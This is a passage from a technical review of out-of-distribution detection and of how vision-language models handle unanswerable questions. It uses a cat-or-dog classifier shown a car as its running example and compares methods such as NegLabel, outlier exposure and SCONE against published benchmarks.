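Researchers who grade such replies automatically also have to decide what counts as declining. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a set of physics questions about videos, counts "neither" in reply to a two-way question as declining, but counts a hedged guess as an answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a second, stricter check for unanswerable questions, which requires the reply to correctly name the missing visual evidence. "There is no cat or dog here, only a car" would pass both tests, while "I can't answer" would pass only the first.

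### Labels written as text

CLIP, the broadly pre-trained model in Averly and Chao's comparison, shows why a longer list of labels helps, although it does not write replies. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a short text such as "a photo of a cat". Training on pictures paired with texts brings the lists for a matching picture and text closer together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its list with the list for each label's text and chooses the label with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. Because the labels are only text, an engineer can add "car" without further training.

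In CLIP, the similarity is typically around 0.3 for a matching picture and text and around 0.1 for a mismatched pair. CLIP divides the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 before applying softmax, which spreads them out. Suppose the car picture has a similarity of 0.20 with "cat", 0.18 with "dog" and 0.30 with "car", giving scores of 20, 18 and 30. Suppose also that 10,000 unrelated labels each have a similarity of 0.12, or a score of 12.

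| Labels available | cat | dog | car | All unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 88.1% | 11.9% | – | – |
| cat, dog, car | 0.005% | 0.001% | 99.99% | – |
| cat, dog, 10,000 unrelated labels | 22.3% | 3.0% | – | 74.7% |

*Invented similarities for one picture of a car.*

Adding "car" removes nearly all the probability from "cat". The unrelated labels also remove most of it because there are so many of them, although none describes the picture and each is a worse match than "cat". A picture of a real cat, with a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", would keep 99.98% for "cat" against the same 10,000 labels. With the extra labels, the softmax no longer compares "cat" only with "dog".

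### NegLabel

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, turn this into a detector called NegLabel. It needs no pictures of outliers and no training. The engineer takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a database of English words, and measures how similar each is to the known labels. The 10,000 words least similar to them become the "negative" labels. For each picture, the detector then computes

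S = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of e^(similarity / 0.01) over the known labels and B is the same sum over the negative ones. A low S marks the picture as foreign. In the invented example, S is 25.3% for the car.

Because A adds up all the known labels, doubt about which animal a picture shows does not lower the score much. A blurred animal with a similarity of 0.25 to both "cat" and "dog" gets 50% for each in a two-label softmax, but its S is 98.9%. The detector can therefore distinguish an ambiguous animal from a picture that fits none of the labels, while outlier exposure leaves the two looking alike.

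A picture of a pet can also match a negative label by accident. If a cat is lying on a sofa and "sofa" is among the negative labels with a similarity of 0.29, S falls to about 73%. Jiang and colleagues limit the effect of such accidents by splitting the 10,000 labels into 100 groups, computing S for each group and averaging the results. The sofa then lowers S in only one group, and the average stays at 99.7%. However, grouping also weakens the combined effect of many negative labels. A group of 100 unrelated labels gives the car an S of 97.1%, compared with almost exactly 100% for a clear cat. The averaged score is useful for ranking pictures but is not the probability that a picture shows a pet.

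Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel with ImageNet's thousand classes as the known labels and four collections of photographs from outside those classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures from the known classes, NegLabel accepted an average of 25.4% of the outside pictures, and its average AUROC was 94.2%. MCM, an earlier method that uses CLIP with only the known labels, accepted 43.9%. The improvement was largest on iNaturalist, from 32.2% to 1.9%, and much smaller on textures, from 58.5% to 43.6%. In a test with only ten known classes, which is closer to the cat-or-dog task, NegLabel accepted 5.1% of pictures from a set of 20 other classes.

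The choice of words matters, since 10,000 random ones raised the average from 25.4% to 34.7%. So does their number:

| Negative labels | Foreign pictures accepted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.1% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% |
| 20,000 | 26.6% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the initial improvement by counting matches. Suppose a foreign picture matches each negative label with a probability of 2% and a picture of a known class with a probability of 1%. With 100 labels, the expected counts are 2 and 1, and chance can easily reverse their order. With 10,000 labels, they are 200 and 100, and random variation is only about 10 to 14 matches. This calculation assumes that the labels are independent and that every new one is as useful as the last. In practice, a longer list eventually repeats itself or includes words closer to the known classes, which pictures of those classes match too.

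The approach suits natural OOD inputs especially well, because most things that people photograph have names. *NegAS* (2026) applies it to object detection, where a system locates and labels each object in a picture, and uses a language model to generate the negative labels. Such a detector could in principle accept the dog and reject the car beside it.

### Questions with no right answer

NegLabel can reject the car but does not decide what to tell the user. The closest direct test of what vision-language models reply is by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. They started from MMBench, an existing collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures, removed those that a language model could answer without seeing the picture, and made the rest unsolvable in three ways:

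- Right answer removed (820 questions). The picture shows a car, the question asks what it shows, and the remaining options are "cat" and "dog".
- Unrelated answers (919 questions). The options come from another question, so they might be "seven" and "nine".
- Unrelated picture (356 questions). The question asks for the breed of the dog, but the picture shows a car.

(The examples are adapted to the car.) The car can fall under the first or the third condition, depending on how the user words the question.

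Miyai and colleagues accept "none of the above" or "I cannot answer" as correct. In the first two conditions they also accept the removed answer, so a model that replies "car" gets full credit. In the third, the model must point out the mismatch or decline to answer. Each model must answer correctly with the options in every rotated order, which makes lucky guesses rare.

The main score is dual accuracy. A model earns a point only if it handles the unsolvable question correctly and also answers the original, solvable version. A model that always or never declines therefore scores zero.

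| Model | Solvable questions | Right answer removed | Unrelated answers | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 → 29.4 | 5.5 → 37.0 | 2.5 → 50.6 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0 | 0.0 → 46.1 | 0.1 → 51.6 | 0.0 → 42.7 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 → 55.9 | 45.0 → 59.8 | 42.7 → 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 → 49.0 | 46.1 → 70.0 | 71.1 → 74.7 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 52.4 → 50.5 | 60.2 → 65.6 | 62.4 → 61.2 |
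| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 → 57.8 | 56.1 → 68.9 | 65.2 → 69.4 |

*Dual accuracy in percent for six of the 22 models that Miyai and colleagues tested, first without and then with an added option such as "None of the above". The second column gives accuracy on the solvable versions of the questions in the first condition.*

LLaVA-OneVision and CogVLM2 answer ordinary questions about as well as GPT-4o, but they almost never reject a bad question unless the answer choices include an option to do so. Across all the models, accuracy on ordinary questions was a poor predictor of whether a model would decline a bad one, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.39.

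Without any hint, GPT-4o handled 90.2% of the unrelated pictures correctly, compared with 70.0% of the questions with unrelated answers and 52.3% of those with the right answer removed. A user who asked for the breed of a car would therefore probably get an objection. The 52.3% probably understates how well GPT-4o would do if asked "cat or dog?" about a car, because many of the questions kept options close to the right answer (two or four cows when the picture shows three), and a car is nothing like either animal.

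Some models fail even when they don't have to interpret the picture. Miyai and colleagues gave models the right answer in words and asked them to choose the matching option from a list of wrong answers and "None of the above". GPT-4o mostly chose correctly, but LLaVA-OneVision and two other open models did very badly, which is like reading "the answer is car" and still choosing "cat".

Prompting models to reason step by step helped where language was the weak point. On questions with the right answer removed, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's dual accuracy from 4.5% to 37.9%, but on unrelated pictures it lowered GPT-4o's from 65.2% to 57.2%. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answer raised the share of removed-answer questions it handled correctly from 52.3% to 75.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the solvable versions from 80.2% to 69.8%.

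### Later tests of when models decline

Instructing a model to decline whenever the picture doesn't support an answer can make it decline almost every question. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, gave this instruction to LLaVA-1.6, an open model from 2024, and tested it on UNK-VQA, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions about pictures. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but the share of answerable questions that it got right fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

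The effect was milder on Miyai and colleagues' unrelated pictures. With the instruction, LLaVA-1.6 declined 97.1% of them, up from 78.1%, and its accuracy on the solvable versions fell from 76.3% to 63.0%. If these rates carried over to a service that receives 950 pictures of pets and 50 of cars, the model would decline nine or ten more of the cars and answer correctly on about 126 fewer of the pets.

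Hasanov and colleagues propose changing the model's internal activity instead. They find patterns of activity that are strong when the model correctly declines and weak when it correctly answers. While the model reads a new question, they strengthen the "decline" patterns and weaken the "answer" patterns, by an amount that depends on how active the "decline" patterns already are. This raised dual accuracy on unrelated pictures from 53.4% to 57.6%. When the right answer was missing from the list, the method reached only 30.2%, while rejecting the model's low-confidence answers reached 41.3%. Their explanation is that the picture and the question still fit each other in that case, so the model has no sign of a problem until it checks the options.

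Not all newer models react so strongly to an instruction. Hasanov and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from 2026, on mathematics problems in text. With an instruction, it declined 82.4% of the unanswerable problems, up from 71.0% without one, while its accuracy on the answerable problems fell only from 71.3% to 67.5%.

The wording of a "cannot tell" option can matter as much as its presence. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on pictures with fog and murky water. At a visibility of 7.8 metres in fog, one Qwen model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions, but "I don't know" for only 53%. Another model, Smol-2.2B, chose the longer option for 96% of questions about perfectly clear pictures. The foggy and murky pictures are closer to the blurred animal than to the car, but the result is still a warning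 for the shelter's programmer. A model might pass over an option that gives the wrong reason for declining, and a sharp photograph of a car is not "too unclear", so "Neither a cat nor a dog" would fit better.

Models also refuse the wrong questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) asked about the positions of objects, some of which were hidden from view. On these questions, no model scored above 55% on both the share of its refusals that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions it refused. *MMPCBench* (2026) combined two faults in one request, such as a missing instruction and a text that did not match the picture. Qwen3-VL models detected at least one fault in about three-quarters of 50 such requests, but the best result for detecting both was 27%. Someone who uploads a picture of a car and asks "Is it a cat or a dog, and how old is it?" may get only part of the necessary correction.

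Users can't rely on a model's tone to spot the guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When models answered a question that left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of just 56%.

### Why models answer anyway

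In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put much of the blame for hallucination on how developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with two options, a blind guess earns half a point on average, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

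Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests rather than add more tests for false statements. Suppose a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and declining to answer earned zero. A blind guess between two options would then lose one point on average, and answering would be worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

This would help with the blurred animal, where the model is unsure which listed answer is right. The car is a slightly different problem, because if every question in a test has a right answer on its list, a model that always picks from the list loses no points by doing so, whatever the penalty for mistakes. The test would also need some questions with no right answer listed, like those of Miyai and colleagues, and would have to give credit for replying "neither" or "car".

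Training models to reason at length before they answer does not seem to solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises and missing information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The benchmark contains only text, so it is indirect evidence about pictures, but a question that assumes a pictured car is a cat or a dog also has a false premise.

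*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline when it is not. If the same holds for pictures, the general model could identify the car and still answer "cat" because the question asked for one of two animals, whereas the two-class classifier may never have learned what distinguishes a car from a pet. Better features would not correct the general model's error, but different training or a "neither" option might.

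Developers say that they train models to refuse. Miyai and colleagues cite OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and suggest that this training is one reason commercial models did better than most open ones. GPT-4o scored 52.3% with the right answer removed, which measures how far the training carried over to one kind of faulty question. Hasanov and colleagues point out that a model declines a harmful request for a different reason than it declines a question it lacks the evidence to answer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests need not teach it to decline when evidence is missing, and a request to label a car as a cat or a dog is harmless.

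## Where the views part: outliers never seen in training, and unseen breeds of cat and dog

Training a classifier on pizzas and aeroplanes, through outlier exposure or a "neither" label, will help it with cars only if what it learns carries over to other kinds of outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that it will, while Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the training outliers have to resemble those the classifier meets later.

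The views also part over whether a system can refuse the car without refusing the borzoi too.

### Tuning on one kind of outlier, testing on another

Researchers have often tuned and tested a detector on the same kind of outlier. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, the first version of their paper on detectors, separate the two steps by using three datasets:

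1. Train on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10, whose pictures the system should accept.
2. Fit the detector by comparing held-out source pictures with a second dataset, which supplies the outliers.
3. Measure accuracy on new source pictures and an equal number of outliers from a third dataset that played no part in the fitting.

They ran 308 such combinations for each method, with datasets ranging from handwritten digits to colour photographs of objects, as well as random noise. The simplest method trained a network to separate the source from the second dataset. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from the third, where guessing would give 50%. When set to accept nearly all of the source pictures, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. On the larger and more varied pictures, every method averaged between 60% and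 78%, and ODIN did best.

Shafaei and colleagues conclude that a larger outlier dataset would not solve the problem, because there will always be kinds of outlier it doesn't contain. Their experiment is weaker evidence against outlier exposure than this conclusion suggests. Each detector saw outliers from only one dataset, and datasets often differ in superficial ways such as sharpness or contrast, which they note are much easier to learn than differences in content. A network that has learned how one dataset looks won't necessarily recognise outliers from another, but training on varied photographs might force it to learn more than superficial differences.

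### A few outside images, or one

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, got much more encouraging results with very few training outliers. They treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal and used the other 29 as outliers in the test. For each normal class, they trained a network to separate its photographs from random pictures in ImageNet-22K. They had removed the thousand standard ImageNet classes from that collection, so none of the outlier classes in the test appeared in training.

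With the whole collection, the average AUROC was 97.7%. With only 64 outside pictures, the network beat the best earlier method in the comparison, which scored 85.7%. Even outside pictures from a single class worked surprisingly well, although more classes worked better.

Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph is so informative because it contains details at many scales, from fine textures to whole objects. To test this, they blurred the 64 outside pictures, and the AUROC dropped quickly even with a little blur. But they blurred only the outside pictures, so the AUROC could instead have dropped because the network learned that outliers are blurry, much as the classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noisy images memorised the noise.

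The same group took the idea further in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), where they found that the method needed about 256 outside pictures to beat a stronger rival. When they trained with a single outside picture, the best one gave an average AUROC of 79.3% over ten ImageNet classes. An engineer shouldn't expect this figure in practice, because they searched for the picture using test results. The worst single picture gave an ordinary classifier an AUROC of 26.3%, which means it usually ranked normal pictures as more foreign than the outliers.

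The results were weaker when the outliers resembled the normal class. With one species of bird as normal and 199 others as outliers, the AUROC was 84.1%. On photographs of manufactured goods, where the outliers were defective items such as a damaged screw, it was around 70%, compared with about 99% for specialised methods. The network also needed more outside pictures when the normal data combined many classes. A cat-or-dog classifier has only two classes, so it probably needs fewer.

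CLIP did even better, with no training pictures for the task. Liznerski and colleagues compared each picture with two texts, "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". This gave an AUROC of 99.9% on the ImageNet classes and 97.1% on the birds. They warn that pre-training may include the kinds of picture later used as outliers, so the outliers in the test may not be unseen.

These AUROCs are not strictly comparable with the 68% accuracy, but the source of the pictures probably explains more of the difference. In the ImageNet experiments, the normal pictures, training outliers and test outliers all came from one family of collections, so the network could not succeed by learning a collection's style. Shafaei and colleagues changed the collection along with the content.

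### Outlier training in OpenOOD

*OpenOOD* is a standard set of tests for detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods and requires that the training outliers and test outliers share no categories. In the previous version some categories overlapped, which turned some of the tests into ordinary classification with known classes.

The tests divide outliers into near and far. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the near outliers are photographs of other objects, while the far ones include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. In ImageNet-200, the known classes are 200 of those in ImageNet. The table compares outlier exposure with plain confidence and two detectors trained without outliers. The first, relative Mahalanobis distance, takes a picture's distance from its nearest class and subtracts its distance from the training data as a whole.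 The second, ViM, combines the classifier's raw scores with a measure of how poorly the picture's features fit the main directions of the training features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
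| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

*AUROC, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Outlier exposure helps more with near outliers than with far ones, although near outliers are usually harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues explain that the outlier pictures used in training, which come from 597 ImageNet classes, resemble one of the near test sets. They conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the later outliers are similar. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure detected far outliers slightly less well than plain confidence did. The training method also matters. On CIFAR-100, a method that trains two output layers to disagree about outside pictures did worse than plain confidence on both near and far outliers.

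The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near outliers as those that differ from the known classes only in meaning, while far outliers also have an obviously different style. A car photographed with the same phone as the pets is therefore a near outlier, even though nobody would mistake it for a dog. The best comparison for the car may be the near column for CIFAR-10, where outliers such as bottles and apples appear in the same kind of small photograph as the known classes. Exposure raised the AUROC on those outliers from 88.0% to 94.8%. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the outliers by how hard they were for existing detectors to identify.

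*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) still uses version 1.5 to compare four ways of training a classifier. Difficult outliers remain hard to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a CLIP-based detector with an AUROC of 96.7% on textures but 84.2% on NINCO, one of the near sets for ImageNet. Generating outliers close to the known classes doesn't necessarily solve this. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains on such outliers, and its method leads the paper's comparison on far outliers. Methods trained on all of ImageNet, which use over 20 times as many ordinary pictures, typically do better on near ones.

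For the car, the evidence favours the second view. Training on a broad pool of photographs seems to help with objects missing from the pool, as long as the new photographs have a similar style. Li, Lu and colleagues are right that this help is unreliable when the new outliers are very different. A network trained on a narrow collection may also learn little except how that collection looks.

A direct test would train the same cat-or-dog classifier with several versions of one pool of outlier pictures. The first version would contain everything except cats and dogs, the second would also leave out cars, the third all vehicles, and the fourth everything man-made. Each version would have the same number of pictures, and the researchers would set the thresholds without using any cars. They would then test on cars from the pool's source and from an unrelated one, such as dashboard cameras. If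 detection of cars hardly changed until all vehicles were gone, the network would have learned something general about vehicles. If it fell as soon as the cars were gone, the engineer would have to predict what users will send.

### One threshold for a dog, a borzoi, a wolf and a car

A detector that catches cars may still refuse too many pets. Suppose its score rises both when a picture's appearance is unusual and when its content is foreign to the two classes. In this invented example, the score is the sum of the two parts:

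| Picture | Right response | Unusual appearance | Foreign content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of a familiar breed | accept | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wolf | refuse | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Borzoi, absent from training | accept | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Car | refuse | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the classifier accepts both dogs and refuses the car, but it also accepts the wolf. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 makes it refuse the wolf, but also the borzoi. At 0.42, it wrongly accepts the wolf and wrongly refuses the borzoi. No threshold gives the right response to all four pictures, because the wolf has a lower score than the borzoi.

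If the engineer cares only about cars, a threshold of 0.65 works well for these pictures. But fog might raise the borzoi's appearance part to 0.85 and its total to 0.90, above the car's. Then no threshold on the total could accept the foggy borzoi and refuse the car. A threshold of 0.20 on foreign content alone would get every picture right, but an ordinary network doesn't output the two parts separately, and one trained only on cats and dogs may have no good measure of foreign content.

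Whether the wolf is an outlier also depends on how the classes are defined. If the animal shelter counts wolves as dogs, the threshold of 0.65 gives the right result on all four of the original pictures. Yang and colleagues' rule for avoiding ambiguous classes would exclude wolves from such a test.

### Counting altered pictures as familiar

Full-spectrum tests measure this conflict by adding altered pictures of the known classes to the pictures a detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues keep the same outliers but add three sets to the ordinary ImageNet photographs: pictures with corruptions such as noise or blur, artistic renditions, and a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this version because the original full-spectrum benchmark was small and its data was missing from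 the official repository.

| Detector | Near, ordinary test | Near, full-spectrum | Far, ordinary test | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

*AUROC on ImageNet, from Zhang and colleagues. SHE compares a picture's features with a stored pattern for the chosen class.*

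For most methods, the AUROC on near outliers fell by more than 10 percentage points. The method with the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, sorts the classes into groups and classifies at both levels. Zhang and colleagues object to this sensitivity because a person sorting dogs from cars would not treat a blurred dog as something new.

Some of the refusals may be useful, however, because the classifier labelled 76.2% of the ordinary pictures correctly but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum set. Refusing a drawing of a dog counts as a mistake in this test, even if the classifier would have called it a cat. The same refusal is correct under Averly and Chao's definition, which depends on whether the classifier would label the picture correctly. The drop in AUROC therefore overstates the harm to someone who only wants reliable answers.

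More varied training helps with both aims. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted and mixed copies of each photo, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near outliers from 61.2% to 69.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied copies make a network rely more on what defines a class. Broad pre-training also looks promising. A classifier built on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier on near and far outliers in both kinds of test, while CLIP was clearly better only on far outliers.

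None of the altered sets tests new breeds. They show known classes in a new style or in new photographs, so a detector could do well on all of them and still reject a clear picture of an unseen breed, such as a borzoi.

### SCONE: a safety margin around the labelled pictures

WOODS makes the conflict worse, because its detector gains by rejecting dim or grainy pictures of cats in the pool as well as cars. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore describe the pool as a mixture of three parts:

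P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) × P_in + π_c × P_changed + π_s × P_foreign

P_in again covers ordinary inputs, P_changed covers known classes whose appearance has changed, and P_foreign covers pictures that fit none of the classes. The weights π_c and π_s are the shares of P_changed and P_foreign in the pool, respectively.

The SCONE method, like WOODS, accepts a picture if its energy is below zero. It also requires nearly all the labelled photographs to have an energy below a negative number η, the margin. If η is −10, clear photographs of cats lie well inside the accepted region, and grainy ones with similar features are likely to stay inside it too. Lowering the energy raises at least one class score, which should also keep the predicted label from changing when a picture is slightly altered.

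Bai and colleagues support this with a theorem for two classes. Suppose every altered picture lies within a feature distance δ of a labelled picture of the same class, and the gap between the cat and dog scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every labelled picture has the right label and an energy below η, the altered pictures also get the right label when

η < −ln 2 − Lδ / 2

With L at 4 and δ at 1, the margin must be below −2.69. A margin of −3 forces a clear picture of a dog to have a score gap of about 6. A grainy picture of a dog then has a gap of at least about 2, which means the classifier gives "dog" a probability of at least about 88%.

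Under the theorem, the detector also accepts the altered pictures, but it would accept any picture. To simplify the proof, Bai and colleagues make the two scores exact opposites, such as 3 and −3. The energy is then never above −0.69, so the detector would accept even the car. The theorem supports the claim about labels but gives no reason to expect good detection.

The pool in the main detection experiment contained ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, copies with added noise (50%) and pictures of house numbers (10%).

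| Margin η | Noisy pictures labelled correctly | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −1 | 55.6% | 2.6% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

*Results on CIFAR-10, from Bai and colleagues. The threshold accepts 95% of ordinary pictures.*

An ordinary network trained without the pool labelled 75.1% of the noisy pictures correctly. Outlier exposure on this pool reduced that to 37.6%. WOODS scored 76.4% when the pool contained no noisy pictures, about the same as the ordinary network, which suggests that learning to reject noisy pictures caused the drop.

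A margin of −10 corrects the labels but accepts five times as many house numbers. When the outliers were scenes from Places365, SCONE accepted 37.6% of them, compared with 30.5% for WOODS and 40.1% for the ordinary network's energy score. SCONE therefore offers a choice of compromises, and the right margin depends on whether mislabelled pets or accepted outliers do more harm.

The accuracy figures also leave out the share of noisy pictures that the system both accepts and labels correctly, which an engineer would need to know. They count every noisy picture given the right label, including any the detector would have refused. Bai and colleagues show that SCONE brings the energies of noisy and ordinary pictures closer together, which is encouraging but doesn't give that share. As in the tests of WOODS, the pool also contained the same kind of outlier as the test.

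### Outlier sets that contain the known classes

A detector can also look bad because a test is wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of several collections that researchers use as outliers for ImageNet classifiers. Many of the pictures showed an object from one of the thousand known classes:

| Outlier collection | Pictures showing a known class |
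|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

*From Bitterwolf and colleagues, leaving out unclear pictures.*

Some of these mistakes come from overlapping categories. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Others come from objects in the background, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. For the cat-or-dog classifier, the equivalent would be a set of car photographs, many with a dog on the back seat.

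Such errors can make a better detector look worse. In one example, a strong network correctly recognised oranges behind a flying fox, but the test penalised its high confidence. A weaker network labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the test counted this as a success. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of pictures with known classes would appear to accept about 57% of the "outliers" in Places.

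This changes how to read some of the earlier results. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's merged system gave an ordinary label to 85.1% of SSB-Hard pictures. If those included every picture that contains a known class, the system labelled about 74% of the rest, which is still poor but less extreme. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such pictures from four collections, a strong network's error rates fell, in some cases by more than half. They fell further with Mahalanobis distance than with plain confidence, so the faulty pictures had also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was.

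Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and they checked every picture themselves. Real failures remain on this set. Their best detector accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, usually because the network classified them as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble bagels. A network trained with more detailed labels identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the difference is visible in the pictures. This supports Li, Lu and colleagues' argument that training labels limit what a detector can find. The cat-or-dog classifier would probably make this kind of mistake more often with a fox or wolf than with a car.

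ImageNet-O has a different bias. Its makers selected pictures on which one network was confidently wrong, so it measures performance on unusually difficult outliers. A high error rate on it therefore doesn't show how often a typical outlier will fool a classifier. Newer papers still use ImageNet-O, including *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which also describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

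### New classes, new styles and familiar backgrounds

Even with a clean outlier set, a detector can succeed by noticing the style of the photographs rather than the unfamiliar classes if all the outliers come from a different source. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from new classes in the larger collection that ImageNet comes from.

They got part of their evidence that newer detectors respond more to unusual appearance than to new classes by comparing pictures at similar distances from the known ones. They divided ImageNet-OOD and a set of artistic renditions of known classes into 100 groups each by their distance from the nearest ordinary ImageNet picture, which they measured with a separate network trained on other data. The detectors reacted strongly to changes in style even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. In the invented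 example, such a detector gives too much weight to unusual appearance and too little to foreign content.

ImageNet-OOD is not a complete test for a pet classifier either. Yang and colleagues removed all living things because the category tree handles them inconsistently, so the set includes objects such as cars but not animals such as wolves. In NINCO, by contrast, more than half of the classes come from a collection of species.

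Backgrounds can mislead a detector. Ming and colleagues found that detection got much worse when a feature such as the background was more strongly correlated with a label in the training photographs. If nearly all the training dogs stand on grass, the detector may treat a car parked on a lawn as familiar and a borzoi on a beach as foreign. A test in which all the cars are on roads would not reveal this problem.

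On the evidence so far, a single score from an ordinary classifier is not a safe way to refuse cars and accept new breeds, because current scores do not distinguish foreign content from unusual appearance. This favours the third view, which is to estimate separately whether any label fits and which one does. The support is indirect, because Li and Hoiem tested new breeds but not cars, and the full-spectrum tests and SCONE's main experiments used changes of style instead of new breeds.

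The missing experiment would train classifiers on Li and Hoiem's 29 training breeds and test them on the eight unseen breeds, on wolves and foxes, and on cars. Each group would appear against several backgrounds and in both clear and poor light. The researchers would remove the unseen breeds from any unlabeled pool and, as far as possible, from the pre-training data, then fix every threshold before the test. They would report the share of borzois that each system accepts and labels "dog", and the share of cars it refuses. If a system with one score did as well on both measures as a system with separate estimates, the extra output would be unnecessary. Wolves should have their own row, so that readers who count them as dogs can leave them out.
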